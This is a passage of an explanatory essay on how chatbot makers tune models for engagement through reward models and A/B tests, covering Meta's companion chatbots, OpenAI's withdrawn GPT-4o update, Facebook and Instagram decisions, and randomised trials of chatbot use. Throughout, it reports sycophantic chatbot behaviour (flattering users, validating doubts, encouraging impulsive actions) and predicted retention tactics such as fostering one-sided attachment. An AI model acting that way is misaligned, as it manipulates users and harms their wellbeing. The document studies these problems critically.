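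The engineers use the annotators' choices to train a reward model. They generate many replies to recent user messages, keep the highest-scoring ones, and train the chatbot to write more like them. They then use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the chatbot towards those of its replies that score higher. Before release, the engineers test the candidate on standard benchmarks and compare it with its predecessor. Then they run the A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic on the new version and another 10% on the old one, for seven days. The next round uses logs of people's conversations with the released version.

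Fresh logs turn out to be valuable. In one live test the engineers compared two chatbots that differed only in whether the prompts for reinforcement learning came from users of the latest version or of earlier ones. The fresher prompts raised breadth by 1.6% and depth by 10.6%, on the two measures of engagement that Meta uses throughout:

breadth = the average, over everyone in the arm, of the share of periods in the week when that person was active

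depth = total activity in the arm / number of people with any activity

Suppose the periods are days, the activity is messages sent, and an arm has four people. One is active on all seven days and sends 70 messages, another sends two messages on a single day, and the other two never open the chatbot. Breadth is (1 + 1/7 + 0 + 0)/4, or about 29%, and depth is 72/2 = 36 messages. If the light user stops using the chatbot, breadth falls to 25% while depth nearly doubles to 70, although nobody sends more messages. A company judged on depth alone could therefore improve its result by driving casual users away. Reporting both measures, as Meta does, makes that easier to spot.

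The percentage gain, or lift, is the new version's figure divided by the old version's, minus one. The eight releases after the launch gave these results:

| Version | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---:|---:|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% |

In Meta's detailed results, six of the eight releases improved both breadth and depth, not the seven reported in its summary. Seven releases improved breadth and seven improved depth, but they were not the same seven. Only versions 10, 11, 13 and 14 had gains on both measures that were clearly larger than random variation. The largest gains, 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, came from different releases.

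If the gains simply multiplied from one release to the next, breadth would have risen by about 21% and depth by about 74% in seven months. The true total could well be smaller, since people may use a new version more in its first week just because it is new. Meta's chart of cumulative growth also includes changes unrelated to the model. Each test lasted only seven days, so none could have detected a dependence that took months to form.

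The engineers also used live tests to settle design questions. Letting people ask a character for pictures raised breadth by 1.7%. Version 10, which let characters send pictures unasked and included other improvements, raised it another 2.1%. Switching from one reinforcement learning method to another added 1.5%.

### What the dashboard left out

For these fifteen versions, Meta reports no measures of users' wellbeing or dependence on the chatbot. The engineers tracked needless refusals, reply length, emoji, lists, walls of text, preachy tone, repeated phrases and how well characters followed their instructions. They also tracked "positive sentiment" in the chatbot's replies, but an increase there would not show that users felt better.

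This is a little odd, because the introduction lists wellbeing among the purposes of the product's conversations. Meta did take safety precautions. Software screened characters, replies and users' prompts, and candidate versions had to pass automated checks and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. These checks look for unacceptable content, but someone could spend every evening with a character whose replies were all acceptable and gradually stop seeing friends.

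Meta had some of what it would need to study dependence. Its software sorted conversations by purpose, with romantic role-play as one category, and the engineers cite research on harmful behaviour by AI companions. When they selected the conversations with the lowest reward scores as hard cases, role-play and romantic conversations came up four times as often as they should have, mainly because long conversations score lower. The engineers treated this as a sampling fault and fixed it. Meta may have studied dependence separately without publishing the results, but nothing in the account suggests that those results could have stopped a release.

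Product teams also track engagement because it is easy to use. *Large Language Models for Social Networks* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes building language-model tools at Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods. For a tool that answered residents' questions, the team had to develop an evaluation system to check whether the answers were truthful and coherent. To write notifications that people would respond to, the team trained a reward model on Nextdoor users' behaviour and retrained it as tastes changed. Zeng and colleagues report that evaluating the notifications posed no challenge because they could use engagement metrics.

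### Why Meta still paid annotators

Although millions of people used the product, Meta still relied on paid annotators' preferences as the main source of reward. The engineers also tried several signals from users, including hearts, thumbs up and down, written feedback, and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. They kept only continuation and thumbs-up, in the minor ranking role already described.

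Besides the flattery at the end of conversations, the engineers found three more faults in the signals. First, feedback often arrives late. If a chatbot asks a sensible clarifying question and then gives a good answer, the user tends to put the thumbs-up on the answer, so training on thumbs favours long answers over questions. Second, the ratio of positive to negative reactions varies with the kind of conversation, so a reward model can score well by distinguishing romantic role-play from picture requests, without learning which replies are better. Third, a user's reaction may reflect the mood of earlier messages more than the reply it is attached to.

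These problems qualify the claim that companies have vast data on how people respond to AI. Companies do have extensive records of behaviour, but using those records to evaluate a particular reply takes judgement, and Meta paid people who could concentrate on the task to provide it. Outside researchers who want to know whether a reply is manipulative have to do much the same.

Paid annotators' judgements also have weaknesses. When three annotators rated the same pairs of replies, training barely improved the reward model's accuracy on pairs labelled with one randomly chosen annotator's judgement (from 59.0% to 60.2% at best, for the type of model that guided training). On pairs where all three agreed, accuracy rose from about 67% to 71%. Much of the apparent error was disagreement between annotators about what is engaging. The labels also went out of date quickly, so Meta had to keep buying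 new ones. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 picked the preferred reply in 61% of that month's live-chat comparisons, but in 50% of those gathered in November, no better than chance.

The company still has an advantage, though not the one its number of users suggests. Meta could draw realistic prompts from current traffic, test every important choice on random groups of users, and learn within a week whether its annotators' preferences had misled it. Chai's results suggest that free signals can also work when a company uses them only to choose among a few replies, without changing the chatbot itself. Han and colleagues' results show what happens when a company optimizes harder for such signals.

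### The failure of version 12

Version 12 shows why the live test was still necessary. Meta's engineers track a win rate, the share of prompts on which the reward model scores the new version's reply above the old one's. For version 12, the win rate was 70.7% on user traffic, the highest of any release, but 43.7% on internal traffic, which comes from the company's own testers and annotators. The live test was more consistent with the internal win rate, as breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%.

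The engineers diagnosed overfitting. Reinforcement learning had pushed the chatbot towards replies unlike those the reward model was trained on, and the reward model's scores for such replies were no longer reliable. The engineers decided to keep win rates below 65%, ideally near 60%, and report that versions 13 to 15 stayed within this limit and recovered.

Their detailed figures don't support this. Version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% on user traffic, above the limit, and produced the largest gain in breadth of any version. Version 11 had reached 66.5% before the rule existed and raised depth by 18.2%. The gap between the two win rates, which was 27 points for version 12 and 11 for version 14, looks like a better warning sign. Any threshold is still partly a guess, because there is only one clear failure to learn from.

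Meta calls version 12 a failure because people used it less. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, lower use alone does not show whether people were worse off.

### How much can a yes-or-no test teach?

Chai and Meta were open about aiming at engagement, but Daniel Paleka argues in *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* that a company could optimise for engagement without intending to. An update meant to fix one behaviour often changes others, and if the company releases only updates that do well on retention, changes that retain users will accumulate. Paleka compares this to evolution, with updates as mutations and the A/B test as natural selection. The process also resembles a simple form of reinforcement learning in which the reward is one or zero and the system keeps only the changes that earn a one.

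Paleka doubted that A/B tests used only to decide whether to release an update had done much to shape chatbots by late 2025, because each test supplies a single bit of information, a yes or a no, which is far less than training on millions of examples supplies. Paleka expected the influence of these tests to grow.

A yes-or-no decision can carry at most one bit of information, and it carries less when the answer is predictable. If seven in eight updates pass, each decision carries about 0.54 bits, so eight releases like Meta's would provide between four and five bits in total. A company that made random changes and used retention only to accept or reject them would learn very slowly.

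In the published loops, user data also shapes the updates that reach the test. Han and colleagues trained their reward model on a million yes-or-no labels, a tenth of them positive. Those labels could carry up to about 470,000 bits, roughly 100,000 times as much as the eight release decisions. Much of that is noise, as the stray goodbyes suggest, but even a small usable fraction would far exceed the information in the release decisions.

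The engineers also learn more from a test than whether to ship. They see how large the effect was, which uses it came from and what went wrong, and they build the next version accordingly, as Meta did in response to version 12. They can also get more information by testing more variants at once. Picking the best of a hundred versions of a chatbot's tone supplies up to 6.6 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 100) from one round of tests. Paleka's estimate is therefore sound for the decision whether to ship, taken alone, but it understates how much information a company gets when it trains on its logs, as Chai was already doing in 2023.

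Paleka's post also lists ways a chatbot might keep people using it without helping them. It might agree with whatever they say, avoid admitting ignorance, encourage one-sided attachment, or end each answer with a suggestion for continuing. It might also recommend a paid upgrade when a competitor offers the same feature free. These are predictions, and Paleka proposes tests for them. Han and colleagues' experiment is relevant to two of the predictions, with mixed results. Training on hearts made the chatbot more gushing, but it asked fewer follow-up questions. What a chatbot learns depends on the exact signal, and training that rewarded continued conversation, like Chai's, could easily lead it to ask more.

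The argument is weakest on what general assistants such as ChatGPT optimise. Paleka infers that retention and engagement are "likely" the main measures, because they are easier to record than helpfulness and closer to revenue. In its account of the overly flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI confirmed that it consulted A/B tests before release. Paleka adds that OpenAI tracks hourly retention to catch faults in Codex, its coding tool. This use is fairly innocent, since programmers who suddenly leave may have hit a bug.

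OpenAI has since brought its testing software in-house. In September 2025 it agreed to buy Statsig, whose platform runs A/B tests and switches features on or off for chosen groups of users. SiliconANGLE (2025) put the price at $1.1 billion, noted that OpenAI was already using the platform, and judged the deal to be as much about Statsig's people as its technology. Statsig's founder, Vijaye Raji, became OpenAI's chief technology officer for applications, and The Decoder's *OpenAI buys analytics startup Statsig and makes its founder the CTO* reports that he would lead the technical work on ChatGPT and Codex. OpenAI's *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025) presents "fast iteration", together with a long-term focus on quality and reliability, as a way to build useful tools. Software like this can compare versions of a product on any outcome the company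 records, so it could compare randomly assigned users' answers to a loneliness questionnaire as easily as their message counts.

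## Cases where live tests and warnings of harm disagreed

When a product change does well in a live test but someone inside the company warns of harm, the company seldom explains publicly how it decided whether to release the change. Three of the better-documented cases became public through an apology, a leak to a newspaper and a lawsuit. These cases can show how such decisions go wrong, but not how often they do, because outsiders cannot count the harmful changes that staff quietly dropped or those that were released unnoticed. People are also more likely to leak or sue over the worst cases.

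The cases help show whether a company had too little data when it made its decision, no measure of the harm in question, or too little willingness to act on what it had measured.

### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. A week after the launch, the company published an explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

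OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, including whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed ChatGPT's memory, and used more recent training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

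A made-up example shows how harmless changes can add up in this way. Suppose the main signal gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If w is the share of the total weight that goes to thumbs, the combined scores are:

candid reply = 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering reply = 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

Training favours the candid reply as long as w, the combined weight on thumbs ratings and other signals that favour the same replies, is below one third. A change that moves 0.2 of the weight to these signals leaves the candid reply ahead by 0.74 to 0.66. Engineers who tested either of two such changes alone would therefore have seen nothing wrong, but together the changes put the flattering reply ahead by 0.72 to 0.68.

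OpenAI's automated evaluations of the combined model before release generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test on a small number of people, which tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. But some of the expert staff who chat with each new model before launch, in what the company calls "vibe checks", felt that its behaviour was slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

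None of the release checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but the company had not added that work to its release process. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. Managers therefore had to weigh a few people's unease against favourable numbers, and they decided to launch.

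The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company has since called the launch the wrong decision. It acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the update could validate doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions.

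For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), the New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users in the A/B test preferred the replies of the new version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The article gives no figure for the increase. By that spring, the share of people returning each day or week had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team. A company spokesperson defended using this measure, arguing that people return because they find ChatGPT useful.

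The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had a more specific objection than OpenAI's own account suggests. One member said HH felt off, and the reporters describe it as too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user extravagantly. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If these employees are right, OpenAI had a fairly clear warning before launch.

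Adding more users to the A/B test would not have shown whether HH was safe, because people can enjoy a reply that encourages a delusion or a reckless plan. The test may even have measured users' preferences accurately. The complaints that followed came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who are as self-selected as people who press thumbs-up, and a typical user may have gone on liking HH. Researchers have since studied the effects of sycophantic replies in experiments with recruited participants.

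OpenAI most obviously lacked a measure of sycophancy, though it could have had one, since its competitor Anthropic had developed such an evaluation in 2022. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a software developer's commentary on OpenAI's account, Willison (2025) argues that the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. Both criticisms seem fair. A feeling that something is "off" is hard to weigh against a rise in daily use, and a sycophancy score would have given the testers numerical evidence. But the company could also have delayed the launch for a week to find out what was bothering them.

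It is not clear from OpenAI's explanations how new the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal was. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and described learning from these ratings as an ordinary part of training. In a longer account days later, it said it had added the signal in this update. Willison was surprised that OpenAI had collected the ratings for a couple of years, apparently without using them this way.

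The company promised to add sycophancy evaluations, improve its A/B tests, and let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a launch even when the A/B results look good. Some updates would first go to users who had opted in to testing, which would bring part of the process closer to a consented study. In its first statement, the company had also promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

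OpenAI's rollback removed the worst of the flattery but left users with a model that the company itself considered too sycophantic. The restored version, called GG, dated from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the "last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding.

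The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. These cases have no comparison group, and with hundreds of millions of users, some crises would coincide with ChatGPT use whatever the chatbot wrote. They also cannot be attributed to the HH version alone, which was live for only a few days. But OpenAI had the relevant records and at the time was not searching them for signs of self-harm or distress. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation.

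In August 2025 GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model and challenged delusions more. A team from Stanford University and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media found that it detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o had, but missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI also began to suggest breaks during long sessions, search conversations for discussions of suicide, and offer alerts to parents.

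In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. The goal does not show that OpenAI broke its promises, since a company can seek growth and still refuse to release a harmful update. But outsiders would find it hard to check whether OpenAI kept them, because the public usually doesn't learn when managers block a launch over a chatbot's tone.

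### Facebook's "bad for the world" experiments

In 2020 a team at Facebook had a kind of measure that OpenAI lacked, a survey asking users whether particular posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes the team's series of experiments, called "P(Bad for the World)", where P stands for probability. Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated bad, which alarmed some employees.

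The team used the survey answers to train a model that predicted which posts people would judge bad for the world. The model could score posts across the platform, including those no one had rated, and Facebook could then show the worst of them lower in the news feed.

In the first live test, the demotion made objectionable posts less visible, as intended, but people also opened Facebook less often. Executives closely watched the number of these visits, which the company calls sessions. An internal summary reviewed by the New York Times described the results as "good except that it led to a decrease in sessions", and gave that decrease as the reason for trying a different approach.

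The second version demoted a larger set of posts, but less strongly. The feed scores each post based on how the user is likely to react and shows the highest-scoring posts first. As a hypothetical example, an 80% cut would lower a post's score from 10 to 2, probably too low for anyone to see, while a 20% cut would leave it at 8, where many people would still see it. Facebook approved the weaker version, which in the live test left more objectionable posts in people's feeds but did not reduce sessions or the time people spent.

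Sessions were a guardrail metric here, a measure that a tested change must not worsen if it is to be released. Companies often use these metrics to stop a profitable change from damaging something else, like product speed. In this case, the guardrail protected usage from a change meant to reduce harm.

Facebook disputed that usage decided such questions. Joe Osborne, a spokesman, said the company never changes the news feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the people talking to the newspaper had no power to make decisions. Under that description, time spent could still have been the main reason for abandoning the stronger version, and the internal summary gives no other. But Facebook did accept a compromise that reduced some of the harm, which it could have refused.

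It is also hard to judge how much usage Facebook declined to give up, because the newspaper's account does not include the size of the drop in sessions. Losing 0.1% of sessions to remove many harmful posts would be very different from losing 10%. "Bad for the world" is also an imperfect measure, since users might apply it to an accurate report of a massacre that they would still want to read. Still, the survey asked people for a considered judgement, which is much closer to what Irving and Askell had recommended than a count of clicks. Facebook had plenty of data and a reasonable measure, so the remaining uncertainty was how much usage it would give up.

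As false claims about the vote spread after the US presidential election of November 2020, Mark Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to Facebook's own quality scores for news publishers. This made mainstream news more prominent and highly partisan pages less so. Employees asked whether this "nicer news feed" could stay, although its effect on time spent on Facebook was unclear. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of cleaning up the platform, said the changes had always been temporary.

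Later court testimony describes a similar choice at Instagram, which Meta, Facebook's parent company, also owns. Stanciuc (2026), in *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*, reports that a former Meta data scientist told a jury in Oakland, California, about a proposal to turn on Instagram's break reminder by default. The witness said Meta rejected it because of core metrics. Only about 0.2% of teenagers used the reminder, so whether it could affect many of them depended largely on the default.

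### Meta's Project Mercury

Project Mercury was an experiment on what happens to people who stop using Meta's products. It became public through a lawsuit in which US school districts accuse Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google of fostering compulsive use among pupils. The districts' lawyers describe the experiment in *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief filed in November to persuade the judge to let the case go to trial. The brief quotes internal documents, but lawyers for one side chose the quotations.

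Meta's researchers designed the study in late 2019 with Nielsen, a market research firm. They planned to ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month, while a comparison group kept using them as usual. They would combine survey answers with Meta's own logs and data from participants' phones. Meta's team considered the design much better than the published research.

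In a pilot study, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and said they compared themselves with others less. Meta then halted the project. According to the brief, its stated reason was that negative media coverage of Facebook had biased participants' answers.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, asked whether the company could really attribute the whole effect to media coverage and perception. One employee wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison, a narrower claim than that Facebook causes depression. Another worried that if Meta hid bad results and they leaked, it would look like a tobacco company that had known cigarettes were harmful. News reports differ on whether staff assured Clegg that the findings were valid. Reuters' *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*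 (2025) first reported that they had, while a later version of the story, The National's *Meta buried causal evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025), mentions only an insistent staff member.

Legal Reader quotes Meta spokesman Andy Stone's explanation that the pilot was meant to test whether the study's design could overcome expectation effects, in which people feel better because they expect to. He said the study ended because the design could not do this. In IBTimes UK's *Meta Buried Research Linking Instagram To Teen Harm*, Stone adds that the pilot showed only that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better without it.

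This objection is serious because participants know what they have given up, as they did in Zhao and colleagues' trial of giving up AI assistants, and researchers cannot offer a placebo version of quitting. Even so, Stone's finding could mean either that these people felt better only because they expected to, or that Facebook really was bad for them and they had noticed. A further study could have tried to separate these explanations, for instance by asking some people to give up a different app that they also believed was harming them. If they felt just as much better, expectation would be the more likely explanation.

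It is normal to stop a pilot with a flawed design. But by the districts' account, Meta neither continued the work nor published the result with its limitations, which is harder to defend. Publication would have let outsiders judge how strong the evidence was. They cannot do so from the brief's description, which omits the number of participants and the size of the improvements.

The districts also allege that Meta misled the US Senate. In December 2020, senators asked in writing whether the company could determine if heavier use by teenage girls was correlated with signs of depression or anxiety. Facebook answered no to both. The pilot alone does not contradict those answers, since it tested a week without Facebook and the brief does not present it as a study of teenage girls. The surveys of teenagers are harder to reconcile with the answers. In a 2019 survey of about 2,500 teenagers, for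 example, one in five said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves. But this was the teenagers' own view of the cause, which is weaker evidence than a measured correlation or an experiment.

In 2018 Meta's researchers also studied compulsive use, surveying 20,000 US Facebook users and matching their answers to a month of activity data. They classed 3.1% as having severe "problematic use" and another 55% as having a mild form. Meta later published 3.1% as an upper bound for problematic use, which the districts call false. That figure leaves out the mild cases, so the dispute depends partly on whether those count as problematic use.

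The following year, a survey of 42,000 people in several countries, with revised questions, put the share at 12.5%. To count, a person had to report two things "very often" or "all the time": feeling guilty about Facebook or unable to control their use of it, and harm to their sleep, parenting, relationships or productivity. Because both the questions and the countries had changed, the increase from 3.1% does not show that the problem had quadrupled. The studies do show that Meta could measure wellbeing on a large scale and connect it to behaviour. Years later, its published tests of social chatbots reported only engagement and the quality of replies.

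In December 2020, a month after the "bad for the world" experiments became public, a senior data scientist at Meta with a doctorate in neuroscience warned colleagues that some users seemed to be addicted. The scientist compared the product's unpredictable rewards to a slot machine's, and worried that rewarding teams for more sessions, one of the company's usual measures, encouraged them to make the product more addictive without making it much more valuable.

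Arturo Béjar, who worked on safety at Meta, gave similar evidence in August 2026 at a trial brought by several states. NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026) reports that he had seen several internal surveys of risks to teenagers, but found it very difficult to get features that addressed those risks released. Meta's lawyer told the jury that the company took the risks seriously, tried to reduce them and did not deceive the public. Béjar left in 2021, so his testimony cannot show how Meta makes such decisions now.

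If the documents and the testimony are both accurate, Meta mainly lacked the willingness to pursue and publish what it found. Publishing does have drawbacks for a company. After the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked some of Meta's research on teenagers in 2021, the company responded with annotated versions that its own researchers thought made them look incompetent. A senior Meta data analyst later told a Tennessee jury that the company should keep user research internal because outsiders would misinterpret it, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. When Meta began following 4,000 US teenagers through a school year in 2023, one employee objected to giving the study a catchy acronym because it would sound more interesting if it leaked. Unfortunately, lawsuits that rely on internal studies may discourage companies from doing them.

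### The litigation so far

By November 2026, Meta had lost jury trials and settled other cases, but the litigation had not resolved the dispute over Project Mercury. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. Meta has appealed (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). Also in March, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay a $375 million penalty for putting profit ahead of users' safety. In August, a judge there ordered Meta to pay $567 million, mostly for treatment services for young people (Associated Press, *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*, 2026).

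The trial at which Béjar testified ended in a settlement on 26 August, eight days after it opened. *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance* (Kanefield, Kron and Craghan, 2026) values the settlement at $17.1 billion, while *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports up to $18 billion, with nearly every US state and territory taking part. Meta will withhold $5.3 billion unless TikTok and YouTube make similar agreements, according to *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million* (Morris). Florida rejected the deal as too small.

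Meta also agreed to change its products. In a statement quoted in Legal Reader's *Meta Settles Social Media Addiction Suit Ahead of Bellwether Trial*, the company lists strict time limits for teenagers, no access at night and no notifications during school hours. These changes are much stricter than an optional break reminder, and they are likely to reduce the usage that Meta's teams had been trying to protect.

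In October Meta settled with two more teenagers, reportedly for a combined $7 million, just before their trial was due to begin. According to Morris, about 9,800 personal injury cases are still pending against the four largest social media companies, about 2,000 of them from school districts. Settlements don't resolve the disputed facts, and a jury can find a company negligent without deciding whether a particular pilot study was sound. Running the full experiment is still the best way to find out whether a week without Facebook makes people less depressed.

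## Randomised studies with consenting participants

Meta stopped Project Mercury after its pilot, but other researchers have since run similarly ambitious experiments on chatbots. Two followed people for four weeks. Shorter experiments have covered flattery, hidden advertising, persuasion, and what companion apps write when someone tries to leave.

### The four-week ChatGPT trial

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran one of the month-long trials together and published it alongside an analysis of ChatGPT's logs. In the trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), adults in the United States talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three interfaces: text, a neutral and professional voice, or a more expressive and responsive "engaging" voice. They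 also randomly assigned each person one of three tasks: talking about anything they liked, discussing a daily personal prompt (such as what they were most grateful for), or a daily impersonal one (such as how historical events shaped modern technology). The combinations of interface and task made nine groups.

Participants filled in four questionnaires, which measured loneliness (scored from 1 to 4), socialising with family and friends (0 to 5), emotional dependence (1 to 5) and problematic use (1 to 5). Emotional dependence covered distress at being apart from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it, while problematic use covered compulsive use that damages other parts of a person's life. The main analysis compared each person's scores in the fourth week with their earlier scores.

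Random assignment most clearly affected how long people chatted. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 4.35 for text. Those who could choose their own topics also chatted longer than those who received prompts. A product team interested in engagement would probably have picked the engaging voice and ended the test.

The table shows the differences in questionnaire scores. The first three columns of results compare randomly assigned groups, with a statistical adjustment for how long people chatted. The last column compares people who chose to chat for longer with people who chose to chat for less time. A dash means the main results mention no difference.

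| Outcome | Neutral voice vs text | Engaging voice vs text | Personal vs open-ended task | One standard deviation more daily use |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Loneliness (1–4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socialising (0–5) | – | +0.03 (p = 0.09) | – | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

These differences are very small. Loneliness had a standard deviation of 0.77 at the start, so the neutral voice's advantage over text is about 0.05 standard deviations. The largest gap between interfaces, 0.11 points on dependence, is about 0.15 standard deviations.

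The adjustment for time also means the first three columns do not come from random assignment alone. The interface affected how long people chatted, and holding that time constant can create a false difference. Suppose analysts compare people who chatted for six minutes a day, who were average users in the engaging voice group but unusually keen users in the text group. If keen users tend to be more dependent on the chatbot, text will look worse than the voice even if both interfaces affect everyone's dependence identically. A company deciding whether to offer the voice would need the comparison without this adjustment, which includes any effect of the extra time.

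Another weakness is dropout: of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 (39%) completed the study. The researchers excluded people who missed three days in a row, sent few messages, answered surveys late or did not keep to their assigned interface. The last rule could not affect all groups equally, because people with a voice chatbot could still type, while the text groups had voice switched off. If exclusions differ between groups, the groups may no longer be comparable.

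Fang and colleagues' p-value of 0.005 for the neutral voice's 0.04-point advantage on loneliness is also puzzling. With about 327 people per interface, a p-value that low would require the starting scores and other controls to explain roughly 94% of the variation in final loneliness, and few questionnaires about feelings are that stable over a month. The evidence for a difference between voice and text is probably weaker than reported.

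The figures in the last column have attracted concern because heavier users ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But the trial does not show that heavier use caused this. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start helps, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might become lonelier and chat more as a result. The same problem affects the finding that the voices lost their advantage among heavy users. To find out what longer use does, researchers would have to assign the amount of use at random, as Zhao and colleagues did when they asked one group to give up AI for two weeks.

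Across all groups, people ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Every participant used a chatbot, so holidays or the season might explain both changes, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge.

### A month with a friendlier chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial much closer to the imagined test of a warmer tone. Researchers at Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, varied how "relationship-seeking" a chatbot was. They use the term for replies that show a personality, joke, simulate emotion, claim lived experience, share confidences or express interest in the user.

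They could have written instructions to the model, such as "be warm", but users can talk a chatbot out of instructions like these. Instead they changed the numbers with which the model represents text internally. At one layer of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, they replaced the usual activations h with:

h + λv

Here v is a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that the researchers had trained to make relationship-seeking replies more likely. The multiplier λ (lambda) sets its strength. At λ = 1 the chatbot is at its friendliest, at λ = 0 it is the ordinary model, and at λ = −1 it is cold and formal. When simulated users asked the chatbot to change its manner, the steered versions shifted by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, while models following written instructions shifted by about four points.

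The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, matched to the census on age, gender and race, and randomly assigned each to one of five doses from −1 to +1. They talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised the topic (personal and emotional matters or UK policy debates) and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Of those who had at least one conversation, 91% finished, with no sign that dropout differed between groups, which is a considerable advantage over the ChatGPT trial.

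After the first conversation, people rated the friendlier chatbots (positive λ) 11 points more engaging than the colder ones (negative λ) on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to find the colder chatbots more engaging. People never found the friendlier chatbots more helpful. A seven-day A/B test like Meta's would have measured the friendlier chatbots' appeal when it was near its peak.

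Attachment showed a different pattern. Averaged over the month, people with the friendlier versions scored 6 points higher on feeling sad that the week's conversations were over, 10 points higher on feeling understood and almost 3 points higher on relying on the chatbot. They also ended the month about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Over time, people became sadder when the week's conversations ended, but felt less understood.

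A moderate dose of friendliness (λ = 0.5) had the strongest effects in most respects, and the friendliest version put some people off. Using another AI model's ratings of 100 chatbots, Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was about as friendly as their own model at λ = 0.28. If that is roughly right, companies were already close to the most appealing dose.

The researchers also wanted to know whether people came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern that psychologists associate with addiction. By their classification, 23% of participants showed it. They express the effect of the friendlier versions as a number needed to harm, the number of people who must be exposed for one more person to be affected:

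number needed to harm = 1 / (share affected in one group − share affected in the other)

The result was 23, equivalent to a difference of about 4.3 percentage points. When friendly chatbots that discussed emotional subjects were compared with cold ones that discussed politics, the result was 11, or about 9 points.

"Harm" is a strong word for this. The study measured wanting with a single weekly question about being sad that the conversations had finished, and most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. People can be sorry to finish something without being addicted to it. All participants could also spend extra time writing the chatbot a goodbye, and 44% did. But goodbyes were common even with the coldest version, and friendlier chatbots did not receive significantly more of them on average.

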